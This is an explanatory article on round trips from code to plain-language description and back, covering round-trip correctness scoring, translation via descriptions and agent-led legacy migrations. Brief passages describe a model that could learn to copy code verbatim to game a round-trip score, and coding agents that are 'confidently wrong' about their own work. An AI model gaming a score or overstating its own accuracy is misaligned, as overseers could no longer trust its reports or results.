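# Describing code and regenerating it from the description: uses, tests, and what success shows about understanding

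## What a round trip from code to description and back is

A language model is a program that produces text after training on very large amounts of it. It can describe code in plain language and write code from a description. In a round trip, a model describes some code, and then a model that cannot see the original writes the code again from the description. Programmers and researchers use round trips to translate programs between programming languages, to rewrite and repair them, to produce training data, and to test models without having to write the test questions.

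In the description step, which researchers often call the forward step, a model describes code in plain language. In the regeneration step, or backward step, a model writes code from that description. One model can do both steps, or two models can do one each. The regenerating model sometimes sees only the description and sometimes has more context. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) replace a stretch of code in a file with a to-do comment containing the description, then have the model fill the gap with the neighbouring lines in view.

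Take a small function in the language Python:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))[-2]
```

The call to `set` drops repeated values, `sorted` puts the rest in ascending order, and the index −2 picks the second item from the end. Given [5, 2, 9], the function returns 5. Given [3, 3, 1], it returns 1, because the two 3s count once. The table shows four round trips for this function. In each case, the regenerated code is what a competent programmer might write, not the output of a particular model.

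| Description | Regenerated code | Result on [5, 2, 9] | Result on [3, 3, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Return the second-largest distinct value in the list." | `max(x for x in xs if x != max(xs))` | 5 | 1 |
| "Turn the list into a set, sort it in ascending order, return the item at index −2." | `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` | 5 | 1 |
| "Return the second largest value." | `sorted(xs)[-2]` | 5 | 3 |
| None; only the name `second_largest` | `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` | 5 | 1 |

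The description in the top row states a purpose but not a method, and the regenerated code uses neither a set nor a sort. "Return the second largest value" omits only the word "distinct", but this breaks the round trip, and only a test on a list with a repeated value would reveal the error.

### When two programs count as the same

The usual standard is functional equivalence, which *EquiBench* (2025), following research on program verification, defines as producing identical outputs for all possible inputs. Comparing the programs' text is not a reliable test of equivalence. The `max` version above shares almost no text with the original, while the faulty `sorted(xs)[-2]` differs from it by a single call. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) checked this on real output using BLEU, a machine translation score based on overlapping word sequences,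 and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

On the list [7, 7], the original function stops with an error because only one distinct value remains. `sorted(xs)[-2]` returns 7, and the `max` version stops with a different type of error. The definition doesn't settle whether two different errors count as "the same output", so somebody has to decide that before comparing the functions.

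Functional equivalence is also undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can correctly decide whether any two given programs are equivalent. To see why, take any program P and write a function that runs P and then returns `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`. This function is equivalent to `second_largest` exactly when P finishes. A procedure that decided equivalence could therefore be used to decide whether any program finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) points out that a proof or a disproof is still often possible for real code. For example, the single list [3, 3, 1] disproves the equivalence of `sorted(xs)[-2]` and `second_largest`.

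Proofs take effort, so most researchers run unit tests instead. A unit test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Allamanis and colleagues use these tests as a proxy for equivalence, partly because well-kept software usually comes with them already. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) states that passing the tests shows only that the two programs behave alike on the inputs tried. For example, a test suite for `second_largest` whose only input was [5, 2, 9] would let `sorted(xs)[-2]` through.

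Research in this area often uses two collections of programming problems with tests. HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which has 974 short Python tasks with three tests each. The usual score on both is pass@1, the share of problems for which a single generated program passes all the tests. To estimate it with less noise, Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and averaged the fraction that passed across problems.

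Small test suites let wrong programs through in practice too. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) extended HumanEval's tests and re-scored the models of the day, and pass@1 fell by as much as 19.3%. Any round trip that relies on a small test suite has the same weakness, because a loose description can look good when no test includes the input that would expose it.

### Where the idea comes from

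Allamanis and colleagues took their inspiration from property-based testing, a way of checking software in which the programmer states a property that must hold for every input and then tests it on many inputs. One standard property is a round trip, in which data that is compressed and then decompressed must match the original. This test is useful because nobody has to know what the compressed data should look like, but for the same reason, a "compressor" that leaves its input unchanged also passes.

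The analogy with code is imperfect because decompression is designed to reverse compression exactly, whereas many different programs can fit one good description. A round trip through plain language can at best recover the code's behaviour, so the natural standard is functional equivalence, not identical text.

The other origin of the round trip is machine translation. Translating a passage into a foreign language and back, to check whether the meaning survives, dates to at least a 1970 paper by Richard Brislin, according to *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026). A related technique, back-translation, produces training data. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) took text in the target language that had no translation, machine-translated it into the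 source language, and trained on the resulting pairs. This improved translation between English and German by 2.8 to 3.7 BLEU points. Chen and colleagues later applied the idea to code. They had a model write several programs for one description, then kept the program from which a second model was most likely to recover that description. This worked better than picking at random, but not better than the simpler rule of keeping the program to which the first model gave the highest average probability.

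The round trip long had a poor reputation as a test of translation quality. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, ran four texts through five free online systems and compared the score of each outward translation with the score of the text that came back. The correlation was −0.04 on BLEU and 0.61 on another overlap measure, which Somers still considered too low to be useful. When those systems failed to analyse a sentence, they translated it word for word, and reversing a word-for-word translation gives back much the same words. The worst translations could therefore get the best round-trip scores. Somers cautioned that both measures reward matching words even when the sentence makes no sense, and that human judges might have reached a different verdict.

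Opinion has shifted since neural networks took over translation. *Rethinking Round-trip Translation for Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reopened the question, and Skorobogat and colleagues argue that modern systems no longer have the copying flaw. In their own test of three openly available models in two modes each, the rankings by round-trip score and by users' ratings had a correlation of 0.94. That is only six data points, and Somers used a different measure from users' ratings. Still, "good for nothing" is no longer a fair summary. Code also has an advantage over prose here, because one can run the result.

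### How a round trip can succeed without a good description

The restatement in the second row of the table is an example of copying, in which the description follows the code line by line, so regenerating the code requires no understanding of its purpose. Someone could turn that sentence back into working Python without knowing why a program would use a set or the item at index −2. Allamanis and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the description step repeats the code itself and the regeneration step copies it out, for a perfect score. They think this is unlikely in models with ordinary training, but warn that it could arise naturally if someone trained a model to maximise the round-trip score. Chen and colleagues had already seen a version of it in 2021, when they graded 1,640 machine-written descriptions by hand and did not count any that just reproduced the function body.

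Copying and describing differ by degree of abstraction, which is how far a description states the code's behaviour and leaves out how the code achieves it. "Sort the distinct values and take the last but one" falls between the first two rows of the table. A description with little abstraction can still fail. In one example from Allamanis and colleagues, a model described a few lines of a Python library operation by operation but missed the condition that governed them all, and the regenerated code failed. A more abstract description of the same lines included the condition and produced code that passed.

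Guessing from context means regenerating the right code from the function's name, the surrounding code or memory, without needing the description. The bottom row of the table is an example. `second_largest` is a stock exercise, and a model that has seen it many times in training may write the version with `set` from memory. If it writes `sorted(xs)[-2]` instead, the code will still pass any test without repeated values. Allamanis and colleagues suspect that HumanEval's function headers, such as one that begins `is_palindrome`, help models guess in this way. To correct for this, they repeat the regeneration with an uninformative phrase in place of the description and subtract that score from the round-trip score to get the lift.

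Names can also influence the description step. One of the most common failures Chen and colleagues saw in their describing model was a description based on the function's name and unrelated to its body. If `second_largest` contained `[-3]` instead of `[-2]`, a model that relied on the name would still write "second-largest distinct value", and the round trip would rightly fail. But when the name and code agree, the same habit produces a correct description and a successful round trip, even though the model makes little use of the code.

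Compensating errors, where the description is wrong but the regeneration step misreads it in a way that restores the original code, are harder to spot. Suppose a model wrongly treats `sorted` as putting the largest value first, and the function's name is hidden. The model then describes `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` as "the second-smallest distinct value". When it regenerates code from that description, it makes the same error and writes `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` again. The new code is identical to the original and passes any test that compares the two, even though the description should have said "second-largest".

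Somers found a real case in translation. An online system turned "tit for tat" into meaningless Portuguese, with the name of a bird in it, and then turned the Portuguese back into a perfect "tit for tat". Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, who use round trips to build training data for hardware design, give a hypothetical version. One model calls every adder a multiplier and every multiplier an adder, and another makes the same swap on the way back. They needed an extra assumption to exclude this before they could prove that a perfect round trip implies a correct description. Without such an assumption, what a round trip by a single model establishes is self-consistency: the model's code and the model's descriptions agree with each other, whether or not either is correct. (The same word also names an unrelated technique, in which a model answers a question several times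 and the most frequent answer wins.)

### Three meanings of "understanding"

Researchers who say that a model understands a program may have any of three abilities in mind.

One such ability is predicting what the program does on any input. For example, a model could work out that `second_largest([3, 3, 1])` is 1 without running the code. Austin and colleagues tested this in 2021 by giving models a short program and an input and asking for the output. Their largest model was right 16.4% of the time when it saw only the code. It was right 28.6% of the time when it saw a plain-language description and two worked examples but no code, and no combination of information raised its accuracy above 29%. They concluded that the model was in some sense not really reading the code.

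Those figures are out of date, and predicting one output is easier than judging whether two programs are equivalent, which requires reasoning about all inputs. Recent results on equivalence are mixed. Sun and Gheyi (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, found that models do not judge it reliably, within one programming language or across two, though the model they used to check whether answers were stable, o4-mini, dates from 2025. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) required computer-checkable proofs for 100 pairs of equivalent programs in each language. Models with similar accuracy on the yes-or-no question differed substantially in the proofs they could construct, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of correct reasoning. The checker at first accepted 40.5% of the proofs from OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, and 73.5%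 once the model had help from the paper's proof framework.

Another ability is tracking changes in behaviour. Deleting the call to `set` from the example changes the function's output only for lists with repeated values, and renaming the function `f` does not change its output at all. A model that tracks behaviour should revise its description after the deletion but not after the renaming. Researchers test whether models notice changes in behaviour by using mutations, which are small deliberate edits that alter what a program does. To test the effect of names, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed variables and functions while keeping the program's structure and behaviour intact. Performance generally fell as the names became less informative or misleading, and the models' answers often shifted toward what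 the misleading names suggested. The effect was smaller where a model could find the answer in the nearby code.

The remaining ability is stating a program's purpose apart from its implementation, such as saying "second-largest distinct value" rather than "make a set, sort it, take index −2". Names matter a great deal here. *When Names Disappear* (2025) gives an example in which a model summarised what a program was for when the original names were in place. When the names were scrambled and the behaviour was unchanged, the model described grid updates and neighbour counts line by line and never named the task. The model may not be entirely at fault, because some of a program's purpose may not be in the code at all. For example, `second_largest` might exist to find the runner-up's score in a contest where ties count once, and a reader couldn't determine that from `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`.

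Someone can have one of these three abilities without the others. They can work out the function's output for any list by hand without noticing what the function is for. A line-by-line narration changes with every edit to the code but still doesn't state its purpose. Someone can also state the purpose correctly but predict the behaviour wrongly. If the programmer had typed `[-3]` by mistake, "second-largest distinct value" would correctly describe what the function was meant to do, but a program regenerated from that description would not match the original.

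## Translating and rewriting programs by way of a description

A current model can translate a program from one programming language to another in a single step, so putting a description in between needs a reason. Any detail left out of the description, like the word "distinct" in the `second_largest` example, will probably be missing from the new program too, whereas a model that translates directly still has `set` in its input.

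One early reason to translate a program by way of a description was that in 2022 some models could write both Java and Python but could not translate directly between them. Explaining a program first also sometimes helps a model translate it. The reason that matters most to companies is that the few employees who understand the old code can correct a plain-language description of it before anyone writes the replacement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes organisations that lost their documentation as staff left, so that their business rules survive only in code that few employees understand.

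### English as a bridge between programming languages

Training a model to translate Java into Python usually requires many programs that exist in both languages, and such pairs are scarce. Back-translation, which Sennrich and colleagues used for English and German, avoids this shortage by having the model generate the missing half of each pair. But the model must already be able to translate a little for its output to be useful.

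Ahmad, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Summarize and Generate to Back-translate*, ran into this problem with PLBART, a model that had learned to write code by restoring damaged programs. In that training, its output was always in the same language as its input, so when they gave it a Java function and requested Python, it returned the Java with slight changes. Back-translation then taught it only to copy, because when the "translation" is a near copy of the original function, the model can recover the original by copying. The trained model translated 0% of the test functions correctly in either direction. Its BLEU score was still above 31, since a copied Java function shares a fair amount of text with the correct Python one.

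English offered a way out. Programmers write comments in every language, so pairs of functions and comments are plentiful even where pairs of Java and Python functions are not. Ahmad and colleagues first trained PLBART on about 417,000 of these pairs, both to summarise code and to write code from a summary. Then they began back-translation. To teach the model to translate from Java to Python, one training step went like this:

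1. Take a real Python function.
2. Have the model summarise it in English.
3. Have the model write a Java function from the summary.
4. Train the translator to turn that Java function into the original Python function.

The model is always trained to output real Python code, so a bad summary makes only the input worse.

The summaries were bad. In the paper's example, a Java function guards against runaway recursion and then tries two parsing rules in turn. PLBART summarised it as a check on whether a generator already exists, and the Python code it wrote from this summary just looks up a name in a collection. Used on its own as a translation method, describing and regenerating got 0.2% of functions right, or about one of the 464 in the test set.

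A description can still be useful for starting training, even when it preserves almost none of a program's behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues used summaries for only the first 200 of 10,000 steps, after which the model translated directly and trained on its own output. The finished model translated 40.4% of functions correctly from Java to Python and 31.9% in the other direction, judged by ten unit tests per function. TransCoder, a dedicated translation model with more than twice as many parameters, scored 46.9% and 32.6%. The summaries seem to have taught the model roughly which Java code corresponds to which Python code. A search through PLBART's internal representations found the right Java counterpart for a Python function 12.5% of the time before the training on comments and 76.3% afterwards.

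### Explaining a program with the original still in view

By 2023 general-purpose models could translate code directly, and researchers began testing whether explaining the program first would improve the translation. In *Explain-then-Translate*, Tang, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 36 translation directions among 19 programming languages. They used a multilingual collection of short problems with unit tests and removed the English problem statements, so the model had to work from the code. Before translating, the model wrote one of three explanations: a few sentences about the program, a line-by-line account, or a line-by-line account that also broke down complicated lines. The source code stayed in the prompt throughout.

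One of their examples is this Python function:

```python
def largest_divisor(n):
    for i in reversed(range(n)):
        if n % i == 0:
            return i
```

A Python function finds the largest divisor of n that is smaller than n. It counts down through `range(n)`, which stops at n − 1, and returns the first number that divides n. When GPT-3.5 translated the function directly into the statistics language R, it started the loop at n. Every number divides itself, so the R version always returned its own input. When the model explained the function first, it wrote that the loop runs from n − 1 down to 1, and its R translation then correctly started at n − 1.

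The same explanation also ends with a mistake. It says that the function returns 1 if it finds no divisor, but the Python code has no such rule. Given the number 1, the original stops with a divide-by-zero error, while the translation returns 1. The translation still counted as correct. No test could have caught the difference, because the original program has to pass the tests too.

The table gives pass@1, in percent, for some of the translations. The last column is for direct translation after the model had seen four worked examples.

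| Translation | Direct | With the best of the three explanations | Direct, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python to JavaScript | 85.5 | 84.8 | 86.6 |
| Python to Java | 76.0 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Python to Julia | 61.6 | 70.5 | 65.3 |
| Python to Racket | 31.3 | 41.3 | 43.2 |
| Lua to Racket | 29.6 | 45.2 | 49.2 |
| D to C++ | 88.4 | 85.0 | 88.4 |

In translations from Python into 18 other languages, the best explanation raised the score by a relative 11.5%. The gain was 14.5% for the languages with the least training data, such as Racket, and 6.2% for the most common languages. When the prompt also included four worked examples, the average gain from explanations fell to 1.1%, and some translations got worse. Examples alone helped more than explanations alone for 16 of the 18 target languages. GPT-3.5 could probably have gotten much of the help that explanations gave it from other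 sources, such as worked examples.

Explanations did the most harm when the model had to explain a language it knew poorly, as in the last row of the table. Tang and colleagues suspect that it made mistakes explaining D and carried them into the C++, and that more detail meant more mistakes. The quality of the explanation does seem to matter, since a much smaller model translated better with GPT-3.5's explanations than with its own in 12 of 18 directions.

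Picking out the good explanations was hard. For Python to Racket, the team generated 20 short explanations per program and one translation from each. A randomly chosen explanation led to a correct translation 41.1% of the time, and a perfect choice would have done so 70.2% of the time, although part of that gap comes from having 20 chances to get lucky. One of their selection rules resembles a round trip. It selects explanations that make the original code probable and are themselves probable given the code. This rule scored 43.5% at first but 40.7% on a larger sample of translations, no better than random choice. For Python to Java, it gained about two points.

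To test how much of a program the description can carry by itself, one has to take the code away. Tai, Nie and colleagues (2025) did this in *NL in the Middle*, with 4,000 translations of programming-contest solutions among C, C++, Go, Java and Python. Their main model was Open GPT4 8X7B, which is openly available and, despite its name, is not OpenAI's GPT-4. It translated 28.6% of the programs correctly when it worked directly from the code, and 10.7% when it first wrote a summary and then worked from the summary alone.

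The best result, 42.4%, came from having the model describe the program as part of its reasoning, with the code still available. Tai and colleagues report this as a gain of 13.8 points over direct translation, but the prompt also included a worked example. Direct translation with an example scored 33.5%, so the description accounts for about 9 points. The benefit also depended on the model. Of two models specialised in code, StarCoder rose from 36.3% to 38.0%, while CodeGen dropped from 18.4% to 4.9%.

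All of these models are weak by today's standards. Even at the time, the proprietary GPT-4 translated 82.0% of the same sample directly, which left far less room for a description to improve the result.

### How much detail the description has to carry

If a description loses detail, a model can try again with feedback. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Equivalent Representations of Code By A Self-Reflection Approach*, do this in a loop. One call to GPT-4o describes a piece of code, and a second call rebuilds the code from the description. A program then compares the two versions and puts the scores into a written template that explains what they measure. GPT-4o uses this feedback and its earlier attempts to write a new description. The loop stops when the scores pass a threshold or the attempts run out, and it keeps the best description. The feedback shows the model how far off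 it was but not which detail it dropped.

Copying the code would defeat the purpose, so GPT-4o also rates how likely it is that the description is not code. The first experiment otherwise allowed any format. Li and colleagues ran it on 500 short Python snippets from the programming forum Stack Overflow and examined the descriptions that scored above 0.9 both for similarity and for not being code. A third of these were nested dictionaries of the code's parts. Almost a third were paraphrased function calls, which, for example, changed Python's `re.search` to `PATTERN_MATCH` but kept the arguments. Plain-English comments made up 0.87%.

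The team was surprised by how little plain English the descriptions contained, and took the formats as evidence of how models comprehend code. The scoring is a simpler explanation. Half of the similarity score measures overlapping text and the other half overlapping syntax, and the loop never runs the code. A description of `second_largest` that led to the faulty `sorted(xs)[-2]` would therefore score higher than one that led to the working version with `max`. This scoring rewards a model for restating the code piece by piece in another notation, which amounts to copying it.

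Some of the descriptions were barely readable. For a call to `date_range`, a function that generates a series of dates, GPT-4o wrote the letters "DR" and the call's arguments between rows of angle brackets. It could turn that back into the original code, so the description scored above 0.9, but it would be little help to a programmer. When Li and colleagues required comments, pseudocode or flowcharts instead, they judged the results clear and useful to developers. The similarity score was the same as before, so the readability in that setting came from the format requirement.

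The size of the piece of code matters as much as the format of the description. Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2025), in *Human or LLM?*, tested whether models write web pages that are more accessible to people with disabilities than the pages human programmers write. A fair comparison requires both to build the same page, but the ten public web projects they chose had no written specifications. So they had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder summarise the existing code and used the summaries as specifications. A separate instance of the same model then wrote the code from the summary, without the original in its context.

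At first they summarised whole files, but in a trial on three of the projects, only 14.98% of the regenerated files could be rendered as web pages. The rest failed because of functional errors and broken dependencies between files. When they instead cut the files into blocks, such as a page header, a single function or one styling rule, and ran the round trip on each block, the rate rose to 93.38%.

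Rendering is a much weaker test than functional equivalence, so Suh and colleagues also inspected the pages by eye to confirm that the main components were in place and the content was unchanged. They accepted small differences in spacing. They had also checked the summaries by hand and added missing information to a few. The high success rate is therefore for a process that included human checking and correction. The process also gave up some abstraction to reach that rate, since a summary of one styling rule can hardly avoid restating the rule.

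Using separate instances keeps the second model from reading the original code, but it may still remember that code from training. The ten projects include the websites of Bootstrap, a popular toolkit for building web pages, and React Native, a popular framework for building mobile apps, and either model may have seen their code. Suh and colleagues found that the models often did better than people on basics such as colour contrast and text alternatives for images, and worse on the more complex labels that screen readers rely on. If a summary mentioned such features, or a model remembered them, the "model-written" page would be partly based on the human one.

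### Rewriting old systems in 2026

Missing details are also the main problem when a model migrates code without writing a description first. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, move 12 features of a shopping-centre management system from Visual Basic 6 to C#. The agent could read the old code throughout and got one attempt per feature. Alves, who maintains the system, had listed 331 rules and database operations in the old code beforehand. The new code reproduced 70% of them overall, with 92% in the simple features but 47% in the two most complex.

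In 94 of the 100 failures, the agent had left something out, and in only 6 had it done something wrong. One omission was a filter that keeps invalid records out of a list of brands. The filter was in the code for the screen that displays the list, away from the main code for brands. Alves and colleagues advise developers to state such restrictions explicitly, but they did not test whether this helps.

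Several tools now produce such a list of rules before any rewriting starts. Google Cloud's *Extract business rules* documents one for mainframe programs, in which the user can narrow the search to, for example, tax calculations. A modernisation plugin for Claude Code, described from a user's side in *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026), goes further. It turns the old program's behaviour into testable rules, each with a reference to the source code it came from, and the user approves a plan before the agent writes anything. The references let a person look up each rule in the code and dispute it, which a free-form summary doesn't allow.

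In *AgentModernize*, Ahmed and Galib (2026) measured separately how well their system extracts an old program's rules and how well it rewrites the program from them. The system writes the rules into a graph of operations, with the conditions that must hold before and after each one, and generates the new program from the graph. One test program blocks orders from suspended accounts, except disconnection orders. Ahmed and Galib had seen a similar exemption disappear from a real telecoms system after 15 years of use, when a translation left it out but still compiled without errors.

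On eight programs of 195 to 310 lines, written for the test, the graph captured 92.3% of the rules that an expert had listed. Yet the programs that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, rewrote by way of the graph averaged only 23.0% behavioural equivalence. From a single prompt, it did even worse, at 12.4%. The stronger GPT-4o and GPT-5.3-codex scored higher from a single prompt than by way of the graph. Tang and colleagues found roughly the reverse in 2023, when larger models generally gained more from their own explanations, but those models still had the source code in the prompt. Ahmed and Galib argue that regulated industries would want the graph anyway, as a record that auditors can inspect.

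In practice, the new code rarely has to be written from the description alone. OpenAI's *Modernizing your Codebase with Codex* (2025), a guide to its coding agent, describes how to rewrite an investment system written in COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks still use. The agent first writes an overview of what the programs do, including risks such as rounding and date handling, and then a design for the new system. The instruction to write the new code refers the agent to both the design and the COBOL programs. This gives the engineers a document to review and lets the agent check the original programs for details the document omits.

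After the rewrite, OpenAI's guide tells the team to run the old and new systems on the same input data and compare the resulting files, tables and logs. The Claude Code plugin does much the same, with a stated tolerance for small differences in decimal numbers. Tests that come from the description cannot replace this comparison. Ahmed and Galib's system takes its expected results from the graph, so if the graph lacks the exemption for disconnection orders, the new program and the tests will lack it too, and only the old program will still have it.

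The comparison needs checking too, because a weak test suite can pass a faulty program. In a 2026 guide based on its own projects, Anthropic tells teams to run their tests on the original program, which should pass, and then on a deliberately broken version, which should fail. The plugin Turner describes also plants defects to see whether the tests catch them. It then rates the result "proven", "partly proven" or "not proven", but even "proven" applies only to the inputs tried.

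In one project in Anthropic's guide, Mike Krieger moved a Python tool to TypeScript over a weekend. He had no test suite that would work on both versions, so Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios through each and compared the output. Krieger counted any change in behaviour as a bug, whereas program repair by round trip depends on losing some of the original's behaviour. Claude then wrote more tests, ran them for four nights, and found small faults that the seven scenarios had missed.

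In a larger project from the same guide, Jarred Sumner used Claude Code to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust without a description of the program's behaviour. The old code served as the specification, and a rulebook set out how to translate its types and idioms. This suits a rewrite that keeps the old structure, whereas Krieger was redesigning his tool and started from a design document. The agents produced a million lines in under two weeks, and Bun's entire existing test suite passed before the new version replaced the old one. Nineteen faults were found afterwards, and all have since been fixed.

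Scientists who rewrite research software have another reason to rely on the comparison: a model's account of its own work can be very persuasive. One case in OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) is RustQC, a rewrite led by Ewels of 15 quality-control tools for genetic sequencing data. It runs more than 60 times faster and gives identical output. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, Ewels found the agents "confidently wrong in ways that are easy to miss", never let them judge their own accuracy, and built a separate set of tests. In Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI*, the model drafts the tests that compare old and new output, but the team decides whether those tests are enough.

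## Round-trip correctness: the 2024 test from Google DeepMind

In 2024, Allamanis and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a score for language models called round-trip correctness (RTC) at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It uses the original code to check what the regenerated code does, much as a team rewriting an old system can check the new program against the old one. Nobody has to write a question or a reference answer for the test.

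The researchers objected that skilled programmers have to write each problem in existing tests by hand, which keeps the collections small and limits them to a narrow range of programming. HumanEval, for example, consists of short standalone exercises. Real software projects contain far more varied code, and the better ones come with unit tests, but few have a plain-language description of every few lines. With RTC, the model being tested writes those descriptions.

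### The score and the lift

For a piece of code c, RTC is the average similarity between c and the code that comes back:

$$\mathrm{RTC}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim D(c)}\;\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim G(d)}\; s(c, c')$$

Here D is the describing model, d is a description, G is the regenerating model and c′ is the code it writes. The function s compares the new code with the original. If s uses unit tests, it is 1 when the new code passes all of them and 0 otherwise. The two E signs stand for averages, which are needed because a model can answer the same request in different ways.

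Nobody can average over every possible description, so the researchers draw a small number of descriptions, m, and a small number of regenerations from each, k:

$$\mathrm{RTC}(c) \approx \frac{1}{m k} \sum_{d} \sum_{c'} s(c, c')$$

Suppose a model describes `second_largest` three times. It writes "the second-largest distinct value" twice and then "the second largest value" once, and regenerates the function once from each description. If the tests include a list with a repeated value, the first two programs pass and the third fails, so the RTC is 2/3.

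The lift subtracts what the model can do without a description:

$$L(c) = \mathrm{RTC}(c) - \mathbb{E}_{c' \sim G(\epsilon)}\; s(c, c')$$

The symbol ε is an uninformative phrase, such as a comment containing only an instruction to implement something. If the name `second_largest` is visible, the model may well write the correct function from that alone and score 1. The lift is then 2/3 − 1, or −1/3, so the descriptions lowered the score. If the name is hidden and the model fails without a description, the lift is 2/3.

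A lift near zero is harder to interpret. Allamanis and colleagues give two possible causes: the descriptions contain nothing useful, or the code is so easy to fill in that no description could help. A third possibility is that gains and losses cancel out. If ten functions are regenerated correctly only with the description, and ten others only without it, the lift is zero.

The lift corrects for guessing from context but not for copying. A description that repeats the code word for word gets the largest possible lift, because it gives the regenerating model everything it needs. The lift also doesn't detect compensating errors, since a wrong description that leads back to the right code raises it just as a correct one does.

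### How they ran the test

Allamanis and colleagues generated three descriptions of each piece of code and regenerated the code once from each description. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to 0.8 for the descriptions and 0.1 for the code. The higher temperature varies the descriptions, while the lower one makes the model produce its most probable code, so a failure reflects the description more than chance. Every model's prompt contained the same three worked examples. With limited time and computing power, the team tried no other settings.

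The same model described the code and regenerated it, so the score doesn't depend on a stronger model making up for a vague description or a weaker one failing to use a good one. The drawback is that the model brings the same misunderstandings to both steps, which is how compensating errors arise. *SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026), a successor to this test, avoids this by having an independent model regenerate the code. It then compares the original and regenerated programs on automatically generated inputs.

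The team also capped descriptions at 128 characters, which is too short for a model to copy out a long passage of code. A model can still copy a short one, and some of the code in the later experiments was only 32 characters long. For comparison, the line `return sorted(set(xs))[-2]` is 26 characters long.

An earlier test did more to prevent copying. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) had models explain HumanEval solutions and then rebuild them from the explanations. They deleted any stretch of 20 or more characters that an explanation shared with the solution, and limited each explanation to the length of the function's human-written description. Allamanis and colleagues describe that test as a special case of their own, one that omits the repeated sampling.

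For their own HumanEval experiment, the researchers removed the human-written description from each function and showed the model the correct solution. The model described the function's body, then rewrote the body from that description and the function's header. They did the same with ARCADE, a collection of data-science notebook problems in which each step builds on earlier ones. One step might be to find the country that received the most aid, and the next to find that country's economic growth.

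### Results on HumanEval and ARCADE

The published paper tests seven models. Its first version tested five, from Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini families, and the table gives that version's results in percent. The score without a description is the RTC minus the lift.

| Model | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval RTC | Without a description | Lift | ARCADE pass@1 | ARCADE RTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
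| PaLM 2-S | 19.5 | 8.3 | 8.5 | −0.2 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| PaLM 2-S\* | 37.6 | 18.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 15.3 | 6.5 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 15.2 | 3.7 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 67.7 | 28.5 | 16.5 | 12.0 | 18.3 | 11.1 |

There is no lift figure for ARCADE. Without a description, a model has no information about which question a notebook step is supposed to answer, so its score would always be zero.

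These models are long out of date, but their scores are still informative. Every model did much worse with its own description than with the human-written one. Gemini Pro wrote a correct function 67.7% of the time from the original problem text and 28.5% of the time from its own description of the solution. The descriptions evidently left out a lot of the information needed to write the functions.

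The lift matters because two models with similar RTC may not describe code equally well. In the table, Gemini Nano 2 and PaLM 2-S\* have almost the same RTC, but Nano 2 gets 15.2 of its 18.9 points without a description, whereas PaLM 2-S\* gets only 8.5 of its 18.3 that way. More of Nano 2's score comes from its ability to fill in a function from its header.

In the published version, Gemini Pro scores 34.8% on HumanEval with a lift of 19.6. It therefore scores 15.2% without any description, more than two-fifths of the total. In the first version, it scored 28.5% with a lift of 12.0. Its score without a description barely changed between the two versions, so the improvement came from the descriptions. RTC scores are therefore comparable only between models tested with exactly the same procedure.

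Allamanis and colleagues' main result is that RTC agrees with pass@1. Across the seven models, the Pearson correlation between the two scores, which measures how close their relationship is to a straight line, is 0.96 on both benchmarks. The Spearman correlation, which compares only how they rank the models, is 0.90 on HumanEval and 0.81 on ARCADE.

Those last two figures appear to be mislabeled. They match Kendall's tau, a different measure of rank agreement that counts pairs. Seven models make 21 pairs, and the two scores order 20 of them the same way on HumanEval and 19 on ARCADE. Subtracting the number of pairs that disagree from the number that agree, then dividing by 21, gives 0.90 and 0.81. The Spearman correlations from the same table are 0.96 and 0.93, so the mistake makes the paper's result look slightly weaker than it is.

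### What a correlation over seven models supports

Seven models is a small sample for estimating a correlation. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten when comparing benchmarks, because correlations from smaller sets depend heavily on which models are included. By a standard calculation, if the correlation over seven models is 0.96, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.99. The correlation is very unlikely to be pure luck, but it can't be described much more precisely than "strong". The calculation also assumes that the models are independent, and the five in the first version all came from one company.

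RTC can probably distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but it is less useful for choosing between closely matched models. On HumanEval, the RTC scores of Nano 2 and PaLM 2-S\* differ by 0.6 points, or about one function out of 164, and pass@1 ranks them in the opposite order.

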